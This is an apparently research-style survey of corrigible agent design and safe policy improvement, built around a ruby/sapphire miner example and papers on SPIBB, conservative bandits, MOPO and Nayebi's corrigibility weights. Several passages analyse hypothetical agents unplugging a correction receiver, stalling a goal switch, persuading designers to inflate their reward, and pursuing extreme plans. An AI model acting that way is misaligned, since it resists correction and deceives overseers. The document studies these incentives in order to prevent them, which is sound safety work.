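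Suppose B takes action a in state s and A makes every later choice. The advantage of the action, written Adv(s, a), is the value of this arrangement minus the value of leaving A in charge throughout. The stepwise rule requires, in every state and for each objective,

Σ B(a|s) · Adv(s, a) ≥ 0

where B(a|s) is the probability that B takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over the actions.

If B obeys this rule, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that it does at least as well as A on both objectives over the whole run. If B makes only the first choice and A makes all the later ones, the rule ensures that the result is no worse than A alone. If B also makes the second choice, neither expected total falls, because B's choice is no worse than A's in whatever state the first step led to. The same reasoning applies to each later choice, until B makes them all.

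Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, prove the same result from an identity due to Kakade and Langford. For each objective,

value of B − value of A = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(s) · Σ B(a|s) · Adv(s, a)

Here ρ(s) is the share of B's discounted time spent in state s. No share can be negative, so if B loses nothing in any state, it loses nothing overall.

A constraint on the whole run requires only that the right-hand side be non-negative for the starting state, so B may lose in some states if it gains enough in others. Every policy that obeys the stepwise rule also meets this weaker constraint.

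The difference can be large for the ruby miner, whose bag holds 12 stones. The switch has a probability of 0.9, A expects 1.2 rubies, and B can bank nine stones by leaving early. Suppose that each hour is one step and that stones stay in the bag until the miner reaches the bank, where A would deposit any rubies it had. Under a whole-run constraint, B can bring up to 7.8 sapphires on the early trip, but under the stepwise rule it can't bring any. If B digs a sapphire in the first hour and A then takes over, A fills the rest of the bag with 11 rubies and expects 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, which is less than 1.2. B can't offset this loss with the rubies it will save by leaving early, because the test assumes that A makes all the later choices, and A won't leave early.

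B may still go to the bank early, because after nine hours of digging rubies, walking there yields nine, while leaving A in charge yields 1.2. Under the stepwise rule, Armstrong therefore gets the early trip he wanted but no early sapphires.

In return, B does at least as well as A from every state, not just on average from the start. For example, if the states are different kinds of patient, a whole-run constraint would let a hospital's system treat one kind worse than the doctors do as long as it treated the others better. The stepwise rule is also easier to compute, because a program can solve a separate small problem for each state.

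### Multi-Objective SPIBB

Satija and colleagues' method is the tested method most similar to Armstrong's design, although their paper doesn't cite him. The program learns only from a fixed set of records produced by a known baseline policy and can't try out actions itself. The user gives each objective a weight, and the program looks for the policy that maximizes the weighted sum while, with high probability, doing no worse than the baseline on any objective, apart from a small permitted error. As with u and w, constraining only the sum would not ensure this.

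The method builds on SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019 for a single objective. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the decision process from the records. If an action led from one state to another in 30 of 100 cases, the estimated probability is 0.3.
2. Calculate an error bound e(s, a) for every action in every state. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records, so four times as many cases halve it.
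3. Use the estimated process to calculate the advantage of every action over the baseline, separately for each objective.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities that give the highest weighted value, subject to two conditions. The expected advantage must be at least zero on every objective, and the new policy π must stay close to the baseline A wherever the estimates are poor: Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − A(a|s)| ≤ ε.
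5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4.

The first condition in step 4 is the stepwise rule. The second is there because the advantages are only estimates. The baseline always meets both, so the program always has a permitted policy.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value on each objective and in every state falls short of the baseline's by at most

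ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

where v_max is the largest value any policy could have. The user sets δ and ε. Extra objectives hardly affect the error bounds, which grow only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The guarantee is weak at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 100. With ε = 0.1, the permitted shortfall is ten times v_max, but the values of two policies can never differ by more than twice v_max, so the theorem rules nothing out. It limits the shortfall only when ε is below 0.02. When ε is at or above 0.02, only the experiments support the method.

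### How the method performed

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Each cell had a 30% chance of containing a pit. One reward favoured reaching the goal quickly and the other penalised time spent in pits. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grids and made baselines of varying quality by mixing the best policy with random moves. They gave the program records of 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 runs. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either reward, and the target was a failure rate below 10%.

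The experiments compared Multi-Objective SPIBB with two simpler programs. One maximised the weighted sum with no constraints, and it failed often however many records it had. The other added the stepwise rule but treated the estimated advantages as exact, and it failed often with few records and less often with more. Multi-Objective SPIBB had a failure rate below 10% at every amount of data, though the rate was higher with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1. So the baseline constraints alone did not protect the agent when it had to estimate the quantities in them, and it also needed a limit on how far it could act on weak evidence.

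The second experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The second was −10 for any treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. In the table, higher survival scores and lower rare-treatment scores are better.

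| Weights on survival and on avoiding rare treatments | Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doctors (baseline) | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| 1 and 0 | Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| 1 and 0 | With the stepwise rule | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| 1 and 0 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1 and 1 | Weighted sum only | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 and 1 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 86.77 | 2.53 |
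| 0 and 1 | Weighted sum only | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 1 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 76.07 | 0.07 |

With all the weight on one objective, the unconstrained program did worse than the doctors on the other. Multi-Objective SPIBB did no worse than the doctors on either objective under any of these weights. It also recommended less aggressive treatment. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. A program that maximised survival alone recommended the drugs in 562 of those 722 states, while Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93.

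These scores are estimates from old records, since nobody treated patients according to the new policies. Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use. Some estimates are hard to believe. A survival score of 97.68 would mean that more than 97% of patients lived, in a group where about 14% died. The formal guarantee gives no assurance here either, because the researchers set δ to 1, at which the theorem holds with a probability of at least zero. They tuned ε on a separate set of patients.

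With weights of 1 and 0, the program scored barely above the doctors on survival, which is odd because the policy it found with equal weights was much better on both scores. The constraints on the two objectives therefore can't have forced it to stay so close to the doctors. The tuning of ε is a likelier cause. When only survival counts, a loose ε lets the program adopt rare treatments that look good in the estimates, and a tight ε allows little except what the doctors already do.

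### Copying because the data are too few

In the ruby miner's case, B copied A when A's plan was already the best for u. An agent that learns from records can copy even a poor baseline, because it can't tell from the records that anything else is safe.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original SPIBB's rule for this as a minimum number of times an action must appear in the records before the program may improve on the baseline there. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that below this minimum, the new policy takes the action exactly as often as the baseline did. The program can redistribute only the remaining probability.

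Suppose the records cover 1,000 hours that A spent at one seam, 980 digging rubies and 20 digging sapphires, and the threshold is 50. Sapphires fall below the threshold, so B must dig them 2% of the time, as A did, however well or badly those 20 hours went. Rubies are the only option above the threshold, so they get the other 98%, and B copies A exactly. With 4,000 hours in the same proportions, the records would include 80 hours of digging sapphires, and B would be free to choose a different split.

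Multi-Objective SPIBB replaces the threshold with the gradual limit in step 4. If the error bounds are 0.1 for rubies and 0.7 for sapphires, moving probability p from one to the other uses p × (0.1 + 0.7) of the allowance ε. With ε = 0.08, B can move up to 10 percentage points. With four times as many records, both bounds halve and B can move up to 20 percentage points, provided the advantages allow it.

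More records help only if A sometimes does something different. If A had never dug sapphires at that seam, no amount of its records would contain evidence about them. In the running example, Armstrong's baseline never leaves early for the bank, so a B that learned only from A's records could not discover that leaving early banks more rubies. Armstrong's B has to know this from a model of the world, or someone has to try leaving early.

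Satija and colleagues also tested a method that checks finished policies instead of limiting each step. It splits the records in two and uses one part to find a promising policy. It then mixes this policy with the baseline in various proportions and uses the other part to cautiously estimate each mixture's value on every objective. If no mixture passes on all of them, the method returns the baseline. In the sepsis experiment with all the weight on survival, it scored 65.95, the same as the doctors' reported score on a test set, so it seems to have returned the doctors' policy.

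On grids with several kinds of pit, each with its own penalty, the earlier results held for up to 17 objectives. With more, both methods became very cautious and usually could do no better than return the baseline. For Multi-Objective SPIBB, the cause seems to be that few changes harm none of 18 objectives, as when each possible future goal has its own floor. The error bounds are an unlikely cause because they barely grow with the number of objectives.

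### Conservative bandits

An agent that can experiment doesn't have to wait for records, but its experiments can do worse than the baseline constraints allow. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this problem using a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website. The company earns a steady income from the current version and can't afford to fall more than 10% below that income at any time.

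A bandit problem is a repeated choice with only one state. In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. One arm is the default, with a known average reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives. The designer chooses an allowed loss α. After every round t, the average rewards of the arms chosen so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, so the company's 10% corresponds to α = 0.1. The agent's budget is the amount by which that sum exceeds the minimum. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a round on an arm with an average reward below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

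The researchers' algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a safety check to a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round, it does the following:

1. Calculate a range of plausible average rewards for every arm from the results so far.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper end, as UCB would. This favours arms that look good and arms that the agent has seldom tried.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing that arm, using the lower end of the range for every alternative arm, past plays included.
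4. Play the arm if this cautious figure is at least zero. Otherwise play the default arm.

The allowed loss, α, determines how long the agent must copy the baseline before its first experiment. The agent has to assume that an untried arm may yield no reward. If it has played the default arm in every earlier round, the cautious budget in round t is (t − 1)μ₀ − (1 − α)tμ₀, or μ₀(αt − 1), which reaches zero when t = 1/α. The agent can therefore first experiment in round 10 if α = 0.1 and in round 100 if α = 0.01. If α = 0, which matches Armstrong's exact floor, the agent can never experiment, even if every alternative is better than the default.

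Wu and colleagues measure the cost of this caution as regret, the reward lost over n rounds by not always playing the best arm. With high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a term that grows slowly with n. Ordinary UCB already has the first part, and the second is the price of the constraint. If the default arm pays 0.5 on average, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20 when α = 0.1 and 200 when α = 0.01. The price hardly grows with n, so its share of each round shrinks towards zero in a long run. The bound on the number of rounds spent on the default arm has the same factor, so halving α roughly doubles it. That bound applies only if some other arm is better. If the default is the best arm, the agent loses nothing by playing it for ever.

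A simpler strategy plays the default arm until the budget can cover the largest loss that later learning could cause. This multiplies the main part of the regret by 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a separate term. Wu and colleagues also prove that regret proportional to 1/α is unavoidable in the worst case, so a very strict floor can cause large regret under any algorithm.

In simulations, the default arm had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three others had 0.4. With α = 0.1, the algorithm eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary UCB. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, also had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, because it guarantees only the total reward at the end.

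Two later papers define the floor differently. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline is a policy whose choice can vary from round to round, which is closer to Armstrong's A than a single default arm is. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards the agent actually receives instead of their averages, for uses such as health care and investment where falling below the floor is unacceptable even if it is due to bad luck.

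In all these bandit problems, the agent maximises the same single reward that the floor protects. A version for u and w would need a separate budget for each, and B could experiment only when both were large enough. A w-maximising B would also have a reason to use up its ruby budget in pursuit of its future goal, whereas an agent with only one reward would gain nothing by doing so. After 1,000 rounds on the default arm with α = 0.1, the budget is 100μ₀, and a round that earns nothing reduces it by 0.9μ₀, so B could work for its future goal for 111 rounds in a row and earn no rubies at all. The stepwise rule would prevent this, but would also stop B from trying any arm it knew to be slightly worse for rubies.

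### Work from 2025 and 2026

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent counterpart to Armstrong's two constraints. It considers a company that sends text messages and wants to improve one outcome, such as how many users it keeps, without harming others, called guardrails, such as the cost of its messages. The method uses data from an experiment to choose from a finite list of policies. With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen policy must do no worse than a baseline policy on any guardrail, or fall short by no more than a set percentage. (Here α is a probability of error, not the allowed loss as in conservative bandits.) The outcome being improved can also be a guardrail. If u and w are both guardrails with no permitted loss, the result is Armstrong's pair of constraints with a stated chance of failure.

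The main difficulty is that the policy that looks best on a long list is often only the luckiest. One standard remedy is to test the winner on held-back data, but this leaves less data for both choosing and testing. Another is to make the test stricter for every policy, but then few pass. Cho and colleagues instead add noise to the selection so that no single observation can affect it much. This limits how much luck can distort the results, so they can use all the data both to choose a shortlist and to test it. If nothing on the shortlist passes, the company keeps the baseline.

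According to the paper's abstract, the method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than the alternatives in a real application, and increased the gains by up to 150%. A better statistical test can therefore reduce copying caused by lack of data without lowering the floor. But the method assumes that today's choice doesn't affect which situations arise later, so it doesn't cover a miner whose early decisions determine what it can do at midnight.

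Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common form with several objectives, in which training maximises one and constrains the rest. A model can stay close to the reference and still do slightly worse than it on every objective, so the penalty doesn't ensure that the model does at least as well as the reference.

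*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) derives its floors from an earlier policy. Its method, MOPO, maximises one kind of preference, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set floors. Good floors are hard to know in advance, so MOPO updates them after every fixed number of training steps. Each new floor is a fraction β, less than 1, of an earlier version of the model's score on that secondary objective. MOPO applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate of the current score, because an estimate from limited data may be too high.

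This baseline moves when the reference model is updated. Suppose β is 0.9 and the model starts with a harmlessness score of 0.6, so the first floor is 0.54. If training pushes the score down to the floor in every round, the second floor is 0.486 and the tenth is about 0.21. The last model would be far worse than the first, even though every version met its own floor. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report such a decline, and they found that regularly updating the reference model made training more stable. But the formula allows it, so a designer who wanted Armstrong's guarantee would have to keep the original model's score as a permanent floor.

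MOPO was tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one test with three objectives, it was used to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the result was compared with PARM, a rival method that needs the user to supply weights for the objectives.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
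| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO avoided the losses that came from training on helpfulness alone. It beat PARM on two objectives but not on harmlessness, so it wasn't a Pareto improvement on PARM. Its floors apply to averages over all the training prompts, like a constraint on the whole run. So a model could meet every floor and still give more harmful answers than its predecessor to some kinds of question, if it gave safer answers to the rest.

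## What could replace the exact constraints?

Under the exact constraints, B turns down 48 extra units of w to avoid losing a hundredth of a ruby. The obvious remedy is to allow B a small loss.

### A small permitted loss

A tolerance ε lowers the floor on the current goal:

E(u|B) ≥ E(u|A) − ε

In the three-action example, digging straight through is worth (10, 2), the brief stop is worth (9.99, 50) and the long detour is worth (8, 60). With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the w-maximising B can make the brief stop and gain 48 units of w. With ε = 0.005, it can toss a fair coin between stopping and digging, for an average gain of 24. The gain is proportional to ε up to 0.01. Beyond that, B has to mix in the long detour to gain more, and another 0.01 of tolerance adds only about 0.05 units of w.

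The trade-off is curved if B can stop for any length of time x, with u = 10 − x² and w = x. The constraint becomes x² ≤ ε, so B stops for x = √ε. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a gain in w of 0.1, and making the tolerance a hundred times smaller makes the gain only ten times smaller.

A small tolerance ε doesn't help when the better action gives up nearly all the expected value on one objective. Armstrong's paperclip maximiser expects 101 units from wrecking the staple company and hardly any from the investment, so ε would have to be close to 101 to allow the investment. With ε = 1 and lotteries allowed, B would still wreck the company about 99% of the time.

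A tolerance also depends on the units of u, unless the designers express it as a percentage, like the allowed loss in conservative bandits. A percentage tolerance depends instead on where u's zero is set. If u counts only tonight's ten rubies, one per cent is a tenth of a ruby. If u also counts 1,000 rubies already in the bank, one per cent is 10.1 rubies, so B could come home with none and still be within the tolerance.

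The u-maximising B has a floor on w, and a tolerance on that floor can affect whether B accepts correction. Suppose the miner that can unplug its receiver has its weight on sapphires frozen at 0.9, and its later self would have enough battery to dig four sapphires. To block the switch, B has to dig 3.6 sapphires itself. It can then dig only 8.4 rubies, fewer than the nine it can collect by accepting the switch. If the designers permit a shortfall of 0.9 on w, which is one sapphire's worth, B needs only 2.6 sapphires and can collect 9.4 rubies, so it unplugs the receiver.

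Tolerances add up over repeated decisions. A miner that may lose 0.01 rubies a night may lose 3.65 in a year. If later losses count for less, by a factor of γ per step, a tolerance of ε per step permits a total loss of ε/(1 − γ). *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) gives the reverse rule, under which a designer who wants to lose at most δ overall can allow a loss of (1 − γ)δ in each state. With γ = 0.99, a total of one ruby allows 0.01 rubies per step.

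Where the trade-off is curved, B gains more by spreading the tolerance over many choices than by using it all on one. Suppose B faces 100 separate choices like the one above, and the designers will accept a total loss of 0.01. If B uses the whole tolerance on one choice, it gains 0.1. If it uses 0.0001 on each, it gains 0.01 per choice, for a total of 1.

### Penalties in place of limits

Many learning programs can't apply a hard limit directly, so designers turn it into a penalty. B then maximises

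E(w|B) − λ · max(0, E(u|A) − ε − E(u|B))

where λ is the penalty weight. The maximum with zero is there for a reason that Wray and colleagues explain: an ordinary multiplier would also reward the agent for staying well inside the limit, which distorts its objective.

The penalty provably deters every violation if λ is at least as large as each violation's gain divided by its size. In the three-action example with ε = 0, the brief stop gains 48 for a violation of 0.01, a ratio of 4,800. The long detour gains 58 for a violation of 2, a ratio of 29. Any λ above 4,800 therefore reproduces the exact floor.

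No weight does in the curved case, because the ratio is x/x², or 1/x, which has no upper limit. Whatever λ the designers choose, B maximises x − λx², so it stops for x = 1/(2λ) and loses 1/(4λ²) rubies. Any finite penalty here therefore acts as a tolerance, even if the designers didn't intend one. With λ = 5, B behaves exactly as it would under a tolerance of 0.01, and with λ = 500 it loses a millionth of a ruby.

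If they choose ε openly and penalise only the loss beyond it, a finite weight is enough. The table compares the curved case with a straight line on which B gives up one unit of u for each unit of w it gains.

| Tolerance ε | Gain in w, straight line | Weight needed, straight line | Gain in w, curved | Weight needed, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
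| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No finite weight |

Wray and colleagues state without qualification that a large enough weight exists. This is true for a finite list of actions, but the last row is a counterexample for continuous actions, which they also set out to cover.

### Ranked objectives

A designer can also rank the objectives and have the agent consider each one only after those ranked above it. Under a strict ranking with u on top, w matters only when options tie exactly on u, so B would hardly ever pick up a sapphire. Practical designs therefore loosen the ranking.

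Wray and colleagues draw the objectives as points joined by arrows, with no loops. Each arrow has a slack, which is how much of the higher objective the agent may give up to improve the lower one. Slack works like a tolerance, but it is measured from the best result the agent could achieve on the higher objective, not from a baseline agent's result.

Ranking one objective first and allowing some slack, instead of matching a baseline, makes a large difference when the baseline is poor. On the night when A expects only 1.2 rubies, Armstrong's w-maximising B also banks 1.2. An agent that ranks rubies first with a slack of one banks eight of a possible nine and brings back one sapphire. The designers don't have to model A, but they do have to choose the slack.

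Wray and colleagues tried their method on a robot in a real house. It had to reach a goal quickly, spend time in a region it was supposed to monitor, and stay out of another region. With monitoring ranked first and no slack, the robot entered the forbidden region and incurred the penalty. With a slack of 100 on monitoring, it went around that region on its way to the goal. In simulation, more slack on the higher-ranked objectives generally lowered their scores and raised the score for reaching the goal. The slack worked as intended in these runs, but they included no comparison with another method.

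Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights instead of slack. His agent can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a person to approve the action or shut the agent down, or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by how far an action changes a set of auxiliary scores compared with doing nothing;
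5. doing the task.

To stop a large gain on one item from outweighing a loss on another, Nayebi bounds the task utility and spaces the weights a₁ to a₅. If the task utility lies between −m and m, and c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, the conditions are

a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + m·a₅

a₃ > a₄/2 + m·a₅

a₄ > (2m/c)·a₅

together with the requirement that each weight be larger than the next. For m = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 will do. Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. Here accepting correction has the largest weight of all, while in Armstrong's design it depends on what happens to suit u and w.

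The last condition raises the same problem as the penalty. The weight a₄ must exceed 2m/c, where 2m is the most the task can gain and c is the smallest violation. If c is 0.001 instead of 0.1, a₄ must be above 2,000, and if impacts can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough. Nayebi suggests two repairs. Rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step keeps the ranking strict, but penalizes the slightest side effect as much as a whole step. Ignoring impacts below a margin gives the agent some room, so it is a form of tolerance.

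The guarantee also has to hold despite errors, since designers would have to train the utilities and the agent would plan imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure in one round by a constant times the total error. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so the bound is uninformative once the error passes 0.09, which is small for a utility that ranges from −101 to 57. Designers can improve the bound by spacing the weights farther apart.

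His theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive than it looks, so the single-round theorem is the useful one for long-running agents. The many-round theorem assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the first four weights plus m·a₅. One of the margins is always smaller than a₄, and S is always larger than 4a₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means the discount factor γ is below 1/9 and the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. The bound on failure also grows by a factor of roughly 1/γ with every extra round, which is about tenfold at γ = 0.1.

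### No floor at all

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values will change should maximise a weighted average of their present and future utilities. An AI system could do the same, including the future utilities that its action would make probable. It would have no baseline and so would never be stuck copying one, but it would also have no guaranteed minimum performance on either goal.

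The approach handles the paperclip case, where every version of B wrecks the staple company. If staples have a weight of only one thousandth, losing 1,000,000 staple units counts as a loss of 1,000, which outweighs the 101 paperclips. This fits Armstrong's conclusion in *Corrigibility thoughts I* that the agent has to care about staples at least a little. That conclusion leaves open how large the weights should be, which determines whether the agent accepts correction.

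Suppose the miner has collected nine rubies, has time to dig nine more stones, and weighs its present and future utilities equally. If it stays a ruby miner, it ends with 18 rubies, which both utilities value at 18. If it accepts a switch to a utility that values each sapphire at k, it ends with nine of each stone. The present utility is then 9, the future one is 9k, and the average is (9 + 9k)/2, which exceeds 18 only if k is greater than 3. The miner therefore resists the switch if each sapphire is worth one point but welcomes it if each is worth ten, which makes the average 49.5.

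So the designers have to make the new goal worth more points, which gives the miner a reason to want it to be worth even more. At 100 points per sapphire, its score would be 454.5. It could also stay with rubies and persuade the designers to count ten points for each, which would raise its score from 18 to 99 without any extra stones. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its measured score without doing more of what its designers wanted. This is a serious flaw if the agent's designers can be persuaded.

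One repair is to give a new utility less weight the sweeter it is. The miner is indifferent to the switch if the sapphire utility has weight 1/(k − 1), which is about 0.11 for k = 10 and 0.01 for k = 100. (For k below 2, no weight between zero and one is enough.) This weighting removes the motive to sweeten, but it relies on the same kind of exact balancing as utility indifference and needs correct estimates of what the miner would achieve under each goal.

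Another repair is to count future utilities only for actions that take little effort, measured for example by the computation they use. Designers could then make an approved switch easy and an unapproved one laborious. But an agent can divide a long campaign of persuasion into steps that each fall below the effort limit, just as small losses that are each within a tolerance add up.

### A target range instead of a floor

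In every approach so far, the agent still maximises something. An old hope in AI safety was to build a satisficer, an agent that only aims for its expected utility to reach a set level. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objects that a minimum doesn't stop an agent from maximising. A maximiser of u achieves at least as much expected u as a satisficer would in its place, so turning itself into a maximiser is a simple way for a satisficer that can modify itself to reach its minimum.

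A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 at the start. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to nine and meets her target. Another commenter noted that an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself, but it would still refuse the nine.

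The argument also applies to an agent with two minimums. When a commenter suggested that several minimums might avoid the problem, Armstrong replied that two minimums N₁ and N₂ reduce to one, on the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂). Taken literally, this is too strict. A fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on each goal, which meets a minimum of 0.4 on both, yet min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) is −0.4 however the coin lands. The reduction works if it instead uses the expected value of each goal, as min(E[U₁] − N₁, E[U₂] − N₂). The commenter fairly replied that with hundreds of goals, anything the designers left out is likely to be connected to something they included, so the agent would find it harder to neglect.

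*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) replaces the minimum with a range. For example, the agent might accept any policy with an expected utility between 4 and 6. Maximising no longer qualifies, because it exceeds the upper limit.

Such an agent can behave oddly. Suppose it has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and must decide its choices in advance, knowing that one of the three will be removed at random. It can meet the target by picking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages exactly 5. No consistent ranking of the actions would meet the target, since reversing any one of those choices moves the average by at least 5/3 and out of the range. The agent may also avoid information. If it wants its estimate to stay near the middle, it does better not to watch a videotape that would settle the question.

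More seriously, setting a range for the average doesn't exclude extreme plans. An agent that wants five rubies on average can carry out a ruthless scheme that yields 1,000 one time in 200. Armstrong concedes this in the post and its comments, where he says the agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. One suggestion there was to set a range for the variance as well.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, turn target ranges into a planning algorithm for several measures at once. The user specifies an aspiration set, a convex region in which the expected totals must fall. For the ruby miner, this could be four to six rubies and two to four sapphires. The algorithm then works as follows:

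1. Find a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures, whose results surround a point in the aspiration set. On the early trip these could be digging only rubies, only sapphires or nothing, worth (9, 0), (0, 9) and (0, 0).
2. In the current state, choose one candidate action freely, and another that leads towards each reference policy's result.
3. Give each candidate its own target by shifting the current one, and shrinking it if necessary, until it lies within that action's reach.
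4. Choose the candidates' probabilities so that the average of their targets lies inside the current target, with as much probability as possible on the free choice.
5. Take an action, carry its target over to the next state after allowing for what the agent has gained, and repeat.

If the aspiration set contains an achievable result at the start, the algorithm's expected result is certain to fall within that set, even if the set is a single point. Designers could therefore use the algorithm to enforce Armstrong's two floors, even when only A's own results satisfy them. They could also add ceilings, but these would rule out some harmless improvements.

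Dima and colleagues propose using the free choice in step 2 to avoid extreme plans. The miner could reach (5, 3) by choosing randomly among the reference policies, with probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, but it would then end up with no rubies on four nights out of nine. It could instead dig five rubies and three sapphires every night and rest for an hour. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions with low variance, few side effects or a close match to a default policy, and avoiding states from which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against fully optimising even these criteria, arguing that a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. These suggestions are heuristics, and the proof covers only the expected totals.

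The proof also requires a finite model with known probabilities in which no state recurs. Dima and colleagues think learned estimates could replace the reference policies' values, but they had only preliminary results for a single measure.

Their measures can include the probability of an event, which suggests a use they don't discuss. The designers of the ruby miner could require that the probability of the signal taking effect at midnight stay between 0.89 and 0.91. B then couldn't unplug its receiver for good, stall until three in the morning, or make the switch certain. It could still unplug the receiver about one night in 90. The range also wouldn't stop B from getting the designers to choose whichever stone is plentiful, because that needn't change the probability of a switch.
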